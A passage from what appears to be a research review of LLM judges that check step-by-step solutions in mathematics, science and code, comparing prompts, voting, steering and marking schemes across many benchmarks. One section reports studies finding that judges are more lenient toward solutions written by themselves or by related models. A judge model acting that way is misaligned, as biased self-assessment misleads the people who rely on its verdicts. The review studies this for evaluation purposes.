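| Qwen3-8B, Hard2Verify | "Strict grader" prompt | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 |
| | With selective steering | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | Its own prompt | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 |
| | With selective steering | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 |

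Both rates improved in two of the three cases. A version that used only the strict push had about the same detection rate on ProcessBench as pushing everywhere, but kept acceptance high. Some of the improvement should be attributed to the extra network, which is in effect a second judge trained on thousands of labelled solutions. The researchers also tuned the strength of the push separately for the easier and harder parts of ProcessBench, which favours their method.

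Like the uniform push, a sentence in a rubric applies to every solution. "Be as critical as possible" covers correct and faulty solutions alike, and a weak judge can't tell which of them calls for criticism. Selective steering did better because it used extra information about each solution, which was already in the judge's activations but which neither prompt had got the judge to use fully.

Wording also can't supply ability that the model lacks, so for hard mathematics the choice of judge matters far more than the wording of its prompt. Even with the stricter prompt and selective steering together, Qwen3-8B found just over one in five first errors on Hard2Verify, while GPT-5 found 63% of them with an ordinary prompt.

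### Leniency towards strong and related models

Weak judges on Hard2Verify all err mainly by accepting wrong steps. In the table of scores above, the share of correct steps accepted stays between 88% and 98%, while the share of wrong steps detected drops from 79% to 10%. On the measures from the previous section, GPT-5 has a d′ of about 2.4 and a criterion c of about 0.4. Llama-3.3-70B has a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of about 1.7, so it is worse at telling right from wrong and also much more biased toward accepting steps. A stricter rubric could in principle correct the bias, but the judge would still have very little ability to tell right steps from wrong ones.

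The ranking of judges roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need a certain level of that ability before it can check solutions at all. A weaker judge would then accept a stronger model's fluent proof because it can't detect what is missing. Claude Sonnet 4 had this trouble with solutions by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It marked nearly every step correct, whichever model had written it, and most of the errors it did find were in its own solutions.

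According to Zhou and colleagues, several earlier studies, including one by Lu and colleagues from 2025, show that models also judge with the same leniency when the solutions are their own or come from a model in the same family. If this holds generally, it matters for PARSE-like systems, in which a large model often checks a smaller one from the same developer. The smaller model's errors should be easier to catch because it is weaker, but the judge could be too lenient because the two models are related.

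The Hard2Verify results on self-judging are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, and it was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5, an unrelated model, was also worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may simply be subtle. To separate this explanation from bias toward a model's own work, a test would need to compare related and unrelated judges of equal ability on the same errors.

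Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three judges to spot. The marking rule may partly explain this. Only 4 of the model's 72 solutions were entirely correct, and every step that depends on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, so a judge that spots one mistake can get credit for many steps.

### Why majority voting finds few extra errors

On Hard2Verify, running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict hardly helps it catch more errors. With the "strict grader" prompt, Zhou and colleagues found that eight votes raised Qwen3-8B's error detection rate only from 18.0% to 18.8%. Acceptance rose from 78.6% to 92.1%, so voting mainly removed false alarms.

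Probability explains much of this. If a judge notices an error in 30% of its runs, and the runs are independent, a majority of five catches it only 16% of the time. At 70%, the majority catches it 84% of the time. Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more common, and a weak judge usually accepts hard proofs. On ProcessBench, where Qwen3-8B already found more than half the errors, four votes raised detection by 3 to 5 points on all four sets of problems.

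Models that vote can also disagree about where an error is. Wang and colleagues had panels of models list the defects in each Hard2Verify solution and found that the models seldom flagged exactly the same step. When a step counted as wrong only if a majority flagged it, the panels detected just 38% to 63% of wrong steps, although 86% to 93% of the steps they flagged were wrong. Counting a step as wrong if any model flagged it recovered most of the detections that majority voting had lost.

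Pandit and colleagues offer a different explanation, that checking a proof is sequential and many quick checks can't replace a careful one. In their test, taking the majority of up to 16 quick runs of gpt-oss-20B barely changed its F1 of about 60 for every step. Letting the model reason for longer raised it to 71. Both explanations could be right, since the judge may usually catch an error in a longer check that it usually misses in a quick one.

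Other ways of combining the runs find more errors. Barkallah and colleagues flagged a step if any of eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps but also raised more false alarms. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b 16 times on each whole solution and rejected the solution if the share of "reject" votes passed a cutoff. They set the cutoff so that at most 5% of correct solutions were rejected. This method rejected 69.2% of faulty solutions, compared with 54.4% for a single run. They chose the cutoff using the same solutions they tested it on, so it might reject a smaller share of faulty solutions on new problems.

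They did better still by splitting the job into two steps. The model first searched the whole solution, and then smaller and smaller parts of it, for possible errors. For each one it found, 16 more runs determined whether the error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. With the same limit on false rejections, this caught 84.7% of faulty solutions. They think this works because checking an alleged error is easier than finding one. A rubric that requires the judge to name a specific error could benefit in the same way if a second check follows.

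### From complete solutions to real prefixes

Nearly all of these results come from judges that saw complete solutions. Such a judge can use later steps to assess earlier ones. An absurd final answer may prompt it to check for a mistake, while a confident, tidy ending may make it less likely to find one. A judge that sees only the first six steps lacks these cues, so its scores could be higher or lower than the published ones. Expert labels for the first error can easily be converted into labels for partial solutions. If the first error is in step 6, the partial solutions that end at steps 1 to 5 are correct and all the longer ones are faulty.

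In the later phase of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the labelled solutions stop at the first error. These truncated solutions make a poor test set because a judge could score well just by always marking the last step as the error. Zheng and colleagues left them out when comparing the size of their set with earlier ones.

Tests of trained step scorers come closer to the task of grading partial solutions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) scores each prefix of a ProcessBench solution in turn and places the error at the first prefix that scores below 0.5. But the scorer has no written rubric, so the result doesn't show how a prompted judge would behave.

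The errors also differ in position. In ProcessBench, many come early, within the first four steps for GSM8K and MATH. In Hard2Verify, they tend to appear in the middle. In PARSE's drafts, they mostly come late, so the judge has more chances to falsely reject a correct prefix before it reaches a faulty one.

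## Comparisons with human markers in science and on partial credit

In science, a solution can fail because of a false fact that looks perfectly normal in the working. Suppose a student has to find how long a 2,000-watt kettle takes to heat 2 kg of water from 20 to 70 °C, ignoring any heat that escapes:

1. The temperature rises by 70 − 20 = 50 °C.
2. The heat needed is mass × specific heat × temperature rise.
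3. The specific heat of water is 2,100 joules per kilogram per degree.
4. The heat needed is 2 × 2,100 × 50 = 210,000 joules.
5. The time is 210,000 ÷ 2,000 = 105 seconds.

The method and the arithmetic are right, but 2,100 is roughly the specific heat capacity of ice. For water it is about 4,200, so the kettle needs 210 seconds. To catch the mistake, a judge has to know the constant or have a reference answer. In PARSE's science mode, the judge must reject false science without a reference.

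### How well judges find errors in science

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,582 model-written solutions in physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, as well as on logic problems. The science questions come from MMLU-Pro. False knowledge, such as a wrong constant, caused 43.5% of the errors in biology, 27.1% in computer science, 19.6% in physics and 13.0% in chemistry. In chemistry, the most common cause was miscalculation, at 46.5%.

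Sun and colleagues had three people with a degree in the subject look for the first faulty step in each science solution. When the three disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could change their minds. Among the solutions that the researchers kept, all three agreed on 76% in biology and 87% in physics. These figures seem to describe agreement after the discussion, so three people working alone would probably agree less often.

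The table gives F1 for naming the first faulty step, without and then with extended reasoning. The last judge is a trained step scorer and has only one setting.

| Judge | ProcessBench (mathematics) | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 → 84.4 | 67.6 → 69.2 | 55.3 → 56.5 | 61.6 → 62.8 | 69.4 → 72.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 → 80.1 | 52.7 → 67.2 | 43.7 → 52.1 | 47.3 → 58.1 | 57.0 → 62.3 |
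| Qwen3-8B | 59.3 → 75.7 | 31.1 → 46.1 | 25.6 → 36.0 | 37.5 → 39.0 | 35.7 → 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 48.7 | 40.8 | 33.6 | 46.2 |

Every judge did much worse in science than in mathematics, though the subject may not explain the whole gap. The science solutions average about 13 steps, compared with 7 in ProcessBench, so a judge has more chances to raise a false alarm.

Qwen3-8B gained 10 to 16 points from reasoning in mathematics, physics and chemistry, but less than 3 in biology and computer science, where miscalculations are rare and false facts are common. Reasoning lets a small model redo a calculation, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. GPT-5.5 gained 11 points in biology, perhaps because it has learned more facts and needs the extra reasoning to recall them.

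Trained step scorers have a similar gap. The four best missed 67% of the false-knowledge errors, compared with 53% of all errors. The gap was about the same for the two trained only on mathematics and the two trained at least partly on other kinds of problem. The four best general models missed 29% of the false-knowledge errors and 27% of all errors. GPT-5.5 missed 16% of the false-knowledge errors, but it flagged errors too readily overall. In 42% of all faulty solutions, including the logic problems, it flagged a step before the one the human markers had chosen.

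### Choosing among answers to GPQA questions

Other studies test judges indirectly, by having them choose among several finished answers. Two of these studies use GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B answer 64 of these questions many times and then judge its own solutions. They averaged several verdicts on each solution and kept the solution with the highest average. This beat a majority vote over the answers by 2.5%, or one or two questions, but used 256 times as much computing power. With less computing power, the majority vote did better.

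Khalifa and colleagues tested whether ThinkPRM, which they had trained on 1,000 critiques of mathematical solutions, would also work in physics. Another model answered 86 physics questions from GPQA-Diamond up to 32 times each. They added up ThinkPRM's scores for the solutions that reached each answer and chose the answer with the highest total. With 32 solutions per question, ThinkPRM outperformed by 8% a scorer built on the same base model, which was trained on about 90 times as many step labels but wrote no critiques. Part of that lead came from a sharp drop in the other scorer's accuracy at 32 solutions. On 200 programming problems, ThinkPRM led by 4.5%.

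So writing a critique seems to carry over to new subjects better than giving a bare score does. But 8% of 86 questions is only about seven, and the test gives full credit for picking the right letter even if the judge missed a false statement, so it can't show whether ThinkPRM would stop at step 3 of the kettle solution.

### When the reference answer is wrong

A reference answer makes up for a grader's missing knowledge, as long as the reference is right and the grader can recognize equivalent forms of it. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference was √6P/18. These are equal, but the benchmark's rule-based grader gave the model's answer a score of 0.

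On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed the grader, the question or the reference in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in 4. On the one benchmark of the three whose grader includes an LLM judge, they blamed the grader in 3 of 22 cases and the question or reference in 18. An LLM judge can recognize that two expressions are equal, but it will reject a correct answer if the reference is wrong.

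On a fourth benchmark, in condensed matter physics, the experts corrected 29 of the 50 questions or their references and dropped one question. With the same LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

For the three public-source benchmarks, the audit covered only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, so it was bound to find false rejections and could not find false acceptances. A reference answer is also of little use for grading a prefix of a solution, which may not yet contain a result to compare with it. The judge needs a worked solution or a marking scheme instead.

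### Marks from judges and from people

Zahradník and Šuppa (2025), in *Trojsten Benchmark*, collected 1,108 problems from Slovak high-school competitions: 361 in mathematics, 479 in physics and 268 in programming. The judge was GPT-4, now an old model. It turned each reference solution into a rubric worth 10 points, then marked answers against the rubric with a comment on every item. (The abstract describes the scale as five-point, but the prompts and graphs use 0 to 10.)

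Five university students with experience of marking these competitions provided the human marks.

| What GPT-4's marks were compared with | Average gap | GPT-4's average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| People using the same rubric, about 120 model-written solutions | 1.05 | 0.9 |
| People marking the same solutions without the rubric | 1.87 | 1.11 |
| Original competition marks, 50 student solutions | 2.2 | 1.1 |

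When GPT-4 and the human markers both used the rubric, nearly all their disagreements came from GPT-4 giving the higher mark. Without the rubric, the human markers relied on their own ideas of what deserved a mark. The gap between their marks and GPT-4's grew by 0.8 points, but the surplus in GPT-4's marks grew by only 0.2, so most of the extra disagreement was a mix of higher and lower marks from GPT-4.

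The human markers also disagreed with each other. Without the rubric, their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their marks may still have been close, because basic kappa treats an 8 and a 7 as a complete disagreement. But no judge could match all of the markers, so some of the 1.87 points must come from the differences between them.

Human markers can agree with each other much more closely than LLM judges do. For *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems, two experts reached an agreement of 0.95 on the quality of the working, compared with 0.81 to 0.87 for pairs of LLM judges. In modern physics, the average mark from three LLM judges differed from the human marks by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. One dispute was about how much of the derivation of an entropy formula the solver had to explain. The expert gave full marks because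 the formula follows from a standard integral.

Agreement between markers also depends on what they are marking. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026), several people marked answers to 50 statistics questions, with 40% of the marks for the final answer, 35% for the steps and 25% for the reasoning. They agreed more on the final answer than on the steps or the reasoning, which are the only parts of an unfinished solution that can be marked.

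### Reference solutions and marking schemes

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, compared ways to help an LLM judge award partial credit. Experts marked 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each problem. On the 41% of proofs that more than one expert marked, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

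Six models then marked the same proofs. The table shows their average distance from the experts in points:

| Judge | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
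| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge much more than the reference solution did. A reference solution shows one way to solve the problem, but not how many points to give for partial progress. With neither, o3 overmarked proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. For every judge except o3, adding the reference solution to the scheme made the marks slightly less accurate, mainly because they became more generous, though most of these differences are within the margin of error.

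The scheme helps partly because it gives the judge the experts' conventions. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead of the one the experts had used, its marks moved further from the experts' marks. A judge with a different but reasonable scheme would therefore look less accurate on this test, even if it analysed the proofs equally well.

The best version, called ProofGrader, gives o3 both aids and takes the median of five runs. Its score was within one point of the experts' score 77.7% of the time. The experts agreed with each other about 10 percentage points more often, and their agreement rate is a fairer benchmark than 100%.

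A scheme can also make a judge reject a valid method. Suppose a student calculates the heat needed for the kettle's water in calories: 2,000 grams × 50 degrees = 100,000 calories, or about 418,000 joules. The answer is correct, but a judge following a scheme with a mark for "states that the specific heat is 4,200" would withhold that mark. Zahradník and Šuppa's markers found that 6.5% of GPT-4's rubrics gave no points for correct alternatives, and 9.7% required every method mentioned in the reference solution when one was enough.

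Ma and colleagues tested whether the judge's instructions could prevent this. A flexible version let the judge give equal credit for valid alternatives, and a strict version required it to penalize any deviation from the scheme. All three judges had both the scheme and the reference solution.

| Judge | Average gap, flexible → strict | Average surplus, flexible → strict | Agreement on ranking, flexible → strict |
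|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 → 1.10 | −0.01 → −0.30 | 0.50 → 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 → 1.23 | 0.63 → 0.32 | 0.53 → 0.48 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 → 1.27 | 0.76 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.44 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need stricter instructions. But the strict instructions lowered all three judges' marks by about 0.3 points, which helps only judges that were too generous. They also made all three slightly worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. Keeping the flexible instructions and subtracting a fixed amount from the generous judges' marks might work better.

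They rank the choice of model as most important, then the context, then the instructions. The order of the first two depends on the judge, since adding a marking scheme improved DeepSeek-R1's grading more than switching from GPT-4o to o3 improved grading without a scheme. The instructions clearly mattered least, changing results by at most 0.2 points. However, they differed only in how to use the scheme, and none changed what to do when in doubt.

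### One prompt or one criterion at a time

A judge can apply a rubric's criteria together or one by one. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recommend a "single rubric", which puts the task, the scale and all the criteria in one prompt and gets the mark from one call to the model. PARSE's prompts are single rubrics, since the judge gets all the rules at once and returns one overall verdict.

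The judges marked 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 long biology answers and the logs of AI agents that had to order DNA. None of this material was mathematics or code. Dev and colleagues used five models, all without extended reasoning, and measured error as a share of the marking scale.

Their main result is a fall in error of 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker judges that also used a single rubric. This shows the benefit of a better model. Measuring the effect of the method requires comparing results for the same model.

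Dev and colleagues found that splitting general criteria into weighted subcriteria raised the error of all five models on both tests where they tried it. GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 23.5% on the harmful requests, but only from 13.4% to 13.6% on the essays. Judging a list of specific items one at a time had mixed results. On the biology answers, which had up to 22 items each, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% but raised GPT-4.1's from 12.0% to 14.4%. With only 48 answers, the smaller change could easily be due to chance.

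Dev and colleagues also tried DSPy, a program that automatically rewrites a prompt to reduce its error on a set of examples. The new prompts did worse than the originals in 19 of 20 combinations of model and test. GPT-4o's error on the essays almost tripled, from 11.9% to 33.3%. DSPy learned from artificial examples, and the researchers suspect that the prompts fitted those too closely. Real solutions marked by experts might work better.

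Dev and colleagues tested splitting the rubric but did not test splitting the work, so their results are not evidence against judging the derivation in a partial solution one step or one prefix at a time.

### Binary verdicts and graded marks

The kettle solution can be marked out of five, with one mark available for each of the temperature rise, the formula, the constant, the heat and the time. The last two columns differ in whether a correct calculation that uses the wrong constant earns its mark.

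| Last step in the prefix | Binary verdict | Marks if carried errors earn credit | Marks if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Temperature rise | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Formula | Correct | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Constant | Incorrect | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Heat | Incorrect | 3 | 2 |
| 5. Time | Incorrect | 4 | 2 |

The binary verdict shows where to cut the solution, but it treats this student the same as one who guessed 105 seconds. A mark of 4 out of 5 gives credit for the correct set-up. Using these marks would cause an error in a program like PARSE, though. The full solution, with its wrong constant, earns 4, while the correct first two lines earn only 2, so a program that kept the prefix with the highest mark would keep the wrong constant. Reporting the marks available up to each point would fix this, because the first two lines earn 2 out of 2 and the whole solution earns 4 out of 5.

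A marking scheme can also specify how many points unfinished work earns. One scheme that Ma and colleagues print, for a problem about polynomials, gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 for a counting argument. It caps the mark at 3 out of 7 if the proof stops there.

*Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an average of 14.5 rubric items per open-ended science question. It checks the final answer separately and gives it the largest weight, so that good working can't make up for a wrong answer. This makes sense when training a model to finish problems, but a rubric for prefixes would have to leave out this check, as it would the ANSWER item in Xie and colleagues' checklists.

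How a rubric treats carried errors matters a great deal in physics. According to *ScienceArena* (2026), which tests models on recent olympiads, the main physics errors start with an early wrong approximation or definition and spread through the later parts. A judge may also fail to apply the chosen rule for carried errors. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM had marked a step incorrect, it became more likely to mark the following steps incorrect too. In the kettle solution, this bias could lose the student the marks for steps 4 and 5 even under a rubric that allows them.

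LLM judges and human markers differ most on partial credit. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), LLM judges made almost no errors on perfect handwritten solutions, but their marks for imperfect ones varied widely. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) compares AI marks with official marks on olympiad exams. The AI gave credit more readily than the official markers for incomplete work and for work that merely looked plausible. Stating the exact physics conditions for each mark helped. Nobody re-marked the exams independently, so it isn't clear how much a second human marker would also have differed from the official marks.

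Graded marks have a clear advantage when a program must choose among imperfect attempts. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and three experts marked all 464. The proofs chosen by a judge that could only answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" averaged 2.48 out of 7. Those chosen by ProofGrader, which gives graded marks, averaged 4.14, and the best possible choices would have averaged 4.62. If all 16 proofs are wrong, a binary judge that rejects them all has no way to pick the one that got furthest. The scale may not explain the whole difference, since ProofGrader also pools five runs.

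## Experiments that change what a judge of code is asked to do

Finished programs make it easy to check a judge, because running them on test inputs shows whether they work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* uses such programs to measure what happens when a judge has to do more than give a verdict. The study covers over 700 short Python tasks, each with a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. The tasks come from HumanEval, from a similar set of exercises called MBPP, and from QuixBugs, a set of 40 algorithms with known defects. Five models judged every program without running it, under three prompts:

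- The first asks only whether the code meets the requirement, yes or no.
- The second also asks for a short explanation.
- The third asks for a verdict and then, if the answer is no, for an explanation and a corrected program.

The table gives the results on HumanEval, with the share of correct programs rejected first and the share of buggy programs accepted second.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
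|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

The longest prompt made GPT-4o far stricter. On the 164 HumanEval tasks, it prevented all 4 of GPT-4o's false acceptances but added 77 false rejections. With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, this prompt is worth using only if a false acceptance does at least 19 times as much harm as a false rejection.

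Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted in the same direction, but much less. Gemini 2.0 Flash seems only to have changed its threshold, since its d′ is about 2.0 under both the first and third prompts. Mistral Small 3.1 became more lenient when asked for an explanation, accepting more correct programs and more buggy ones, then stricter when also asked for a fix. Llama 3.1 8B rejected most correct programs under every prompt, and its d′ fell from about 0.8 to 0.5.

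The exact rates are less certain than they look in the table. When the researchers ran the longest prompt again for a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 46.0% of the correct HumanEval programs instead of 36.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 25.0% instead of 34.1%, which removes its apparent increase. An earlier version of the study by the same two researchers, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), used only correct programs. GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of them with the shortest prompt and 89.0% with the longest. GPT-4o therefore rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt in both studies, but its rates with the shortest prompt differed by over 20 percentage points. The models are also old. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, has had several successors.

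### How a later request can change the verdict

Both longer prompts ask for the verdict first, so the explanation can't have influenced it. But the model reads the whole prompt before it answers, and a request for a corrected program may suggest that the program needs correcting. The longest prompt also requires an explanation and a fix only after a "no", so a "yes" leaves most of the requested work undone. Either of these could make a "no" more likely.

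Some of the explanations contradict the verdicts they follow. GPT-4o checked the replies for such contradictions and found 61 in its own. In 93% of these, the verdict was "no" but the explanation described the code as correct. It found 147 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's replies, and 88% of those went the other way, with a "yes" followed by a list of faults. Asking for the explanation before the verdict might have prevented some of these contradictions.

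The 2025 study tried two prompts in which the judge analyses the code before deciding and is not asked to fix it. In the "two-phase" prompt, the judge lists what the requirement demands and checks the code against each item. In the "behavioural comparison" prompt, it describes what the program should do and what the code does, then compares the two. The table shows the share of correct programs accepted.

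| Judge and tasks | Verdict only | Two-phase | Behavioural comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 52.4% | 72.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 63.7% | 48.3% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 59.1% | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 66.5% | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 78.0% | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 56.9% | 66.1% | 62.7% |

Most of the changes are improvements, but the two-phase prompt lowered GPT-4o's score on MBPP by 15 points. A list of obligations gives the judge more places to find a failure and may include some that are not in the requirement. Jin and Chen tested only correct programs, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The gains could therefore come from better checking or from leniency. Nobody has tested the order of verdict and explanation with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

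### Invented errors and invented requirements

The 2026 study also classified the reasons the judge gave for 4,190 false rejections under the two longer prompts. In 48.2% of these rejections, the judge claimed that the logic was wrong or a step was missing, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. It added a requirement in 14.1%, claimed an error at a boundary (such as using < instead of ≤) in 13.2%, and misread the requirement in 11.7%. Complaints about style, speed and rounding were rare.

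A judge can invent a requirement that sounds like good engineering. Suppose the earlier function for the largest number in a list started from the first number instead of 0. It would handle negative numbers correctly but crash on an empty list. If the task doesn't mention empty lists, a judge that rejects the program for that crash has added a requirement to the task.

Sometimes the rubric adds a requirement that the task doesn't state. Under a judging prompt in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), the judge has to check whether the code handles invalid input types properly and is efficient enough for harder inputs. A judge that objected to missing error handling would be following those instructions. To count invented requirements, a researcher therefore has to compare the judge's reasons with both the task and the rubric.

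PARSE's code mode allows poor style and minor inefficiency, which were among the rarer complaints. Its requirement of a definite bug matters more, because it applies to the unsupported claims about logic and boundaries. But the judge may still be sure of a bug that doesn't exist.

Judges can also reject buggy code for the wrong reason. When the five models correctly rejected a program under the longest prompt, their explanations matched the symptom (such as a wrong output) at least 91% of the time. They matched the type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks. GPT-4o did this matching too, so the figures depend on its judgment. A second check that dismissed every rejection with a mistaken diagnosis would discard many correct rejections. It would be fairer to check whether the program fails as the explanation describes.

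The study's own remedy goes some way towards this by treating the judge's corrected program as evidence. If the judge says "no" and supplies a fix, the filter runs both programs on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o:

1. If both programs pass and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary, so the verdict becomes "yes".
2. If the original passes and the fix fails, the judge has broken a working program, and the verdict again becomes "yes".
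3. If the original fails and the fix passes, the "no" stands.
4. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the judge try again up to twice. If that settles nothing, the original verdict stands.

Averaged over the five models, false rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false acceptances rose from about 3.7% to 4.6%. On MBPP, false rejections fell from 69.0% to 28.9%. These changes are weak evidence of what the judge contributes, since anyone who has the benchmark's tests can run them without a judge. The correct programs should pass those tests, so some of the remaining false rejections presumably come from the extra tests, which may also contain invented requirements. The filter also needs a program that runs, and half a function usually doesn't.

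### Strict and flexible instructions for newer judges

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tests newer models on the RuVerBench dataset. Each of its 2,458 items pairs finished work with one criterion, and the judge decides whether the work meets it. In 843 items, the work is the full record of a coding agent, a model that reads files, edits them and runs commands to complete a programming task. These records average 49,400 tokens. The other 1,615 items concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens.

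Two groups of people labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers then settled the disagreements. Measured against the final labels, the two groups averaged a balanced accuracy of 90.5 on coding and 94.5 on research reports. The best judges scored about the same, with 89.4 for GPT-5.4 on coding and 94.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on research reports. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the final labels came largely from the same people's answers.

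Six models then judged a fifth of the items again with a sentence or two added to the default prompt. The default coding prompt calls for "success" if the agent clearly followed the requirement and "fail" if the agent clearly violated the requirement or ignored it when it applied. The strict addition allows "success" only for explicit and complete compliance and requires "fail" if compliance is implicit, ambiguous or partial. The flexible addition allows different wording or order as long as the meaning is the same.

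The table lists the judges from strongest to weakest on coding and shows how many points each addition gained or lost them.

| Judge | Default score, all coding items | Coding, flexible | Coding, strict | Research, flexible | Research, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3 | −2.5 | −9.2 | +1.8 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.3 | −8.1 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −2.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.8 | −4.1 | −4.6 | +2.4 | −2.9 |
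| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78.7 | +1.8 | +2.8 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1 | −5.6 | +8.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.0 | −5.2 | +11.8 | −0.7 | +0.4 |

The strict prompt lowered the scores of the three strongest judges and raised those of the three weakest. A judge's strength predicts the size of the change much less well than its direction. The paper concludes that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six on coding, had the second-largest change. The direction probably differed because the weaker judges were too willing to believe that the agent had complied, so the strict prompt corrected them but made the stronger judges too strict. This explanation is untested, because the paper doesn't give separate false acceptance and false rejection rates for these runs.

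A judge's coding score had a standard deviation of only 0.25 to 1.08 points across reruns of the same prompt, so chance variation doesn't explain Kimi K2.6's loss. The small number of failures is a bigger concern. The agent met the criterion in 698 of the 843 coding items, so a fifth of the set contains only about 29 failures. The score weights four categories equally, and the smallest has about 18 items in that fifth, with perhaps 3 failures. A different verdict on one of those failures would move the overall score by about 4 points.

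RuVerBench's human labelling rules also favour strict judges. They require positive evidence that the criterion was met, and the absence of a visible violation isn't enough. PARSE's code mode does the opposite and accepts work unless it contains a definite fault, so a judge that followed PARSE's rule perfectly could still lose marks on RuVerBench.

### Judges that are strict in one field and lenient in another

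The researchers also examined the mistakes of the strongest judges. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding agents and often treated optional or inapplicable conditions as requirements. With research reports, it tended to accept partial reasoning and near-matches. Claude Opus 4.7 was fairly permissive about coding but strict about facts and formatting in research reports. Newer judges still invent requirements. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a report that described GitHub's filters for code copied from public sources because the report never explicitly called the filters a necessary safeguard, although the criterion didn't require those words.

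This makes it hard to write one tie-breaker for all subjects. "When in doubt, answer Correct" might help GPT-5.4 judge code but make it worse at judging research. PARSE has separate rules for each subject, which is sensible, but different judges would need leniency in different places. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made largely different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding.

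### Several criteria in one call and repeated votes

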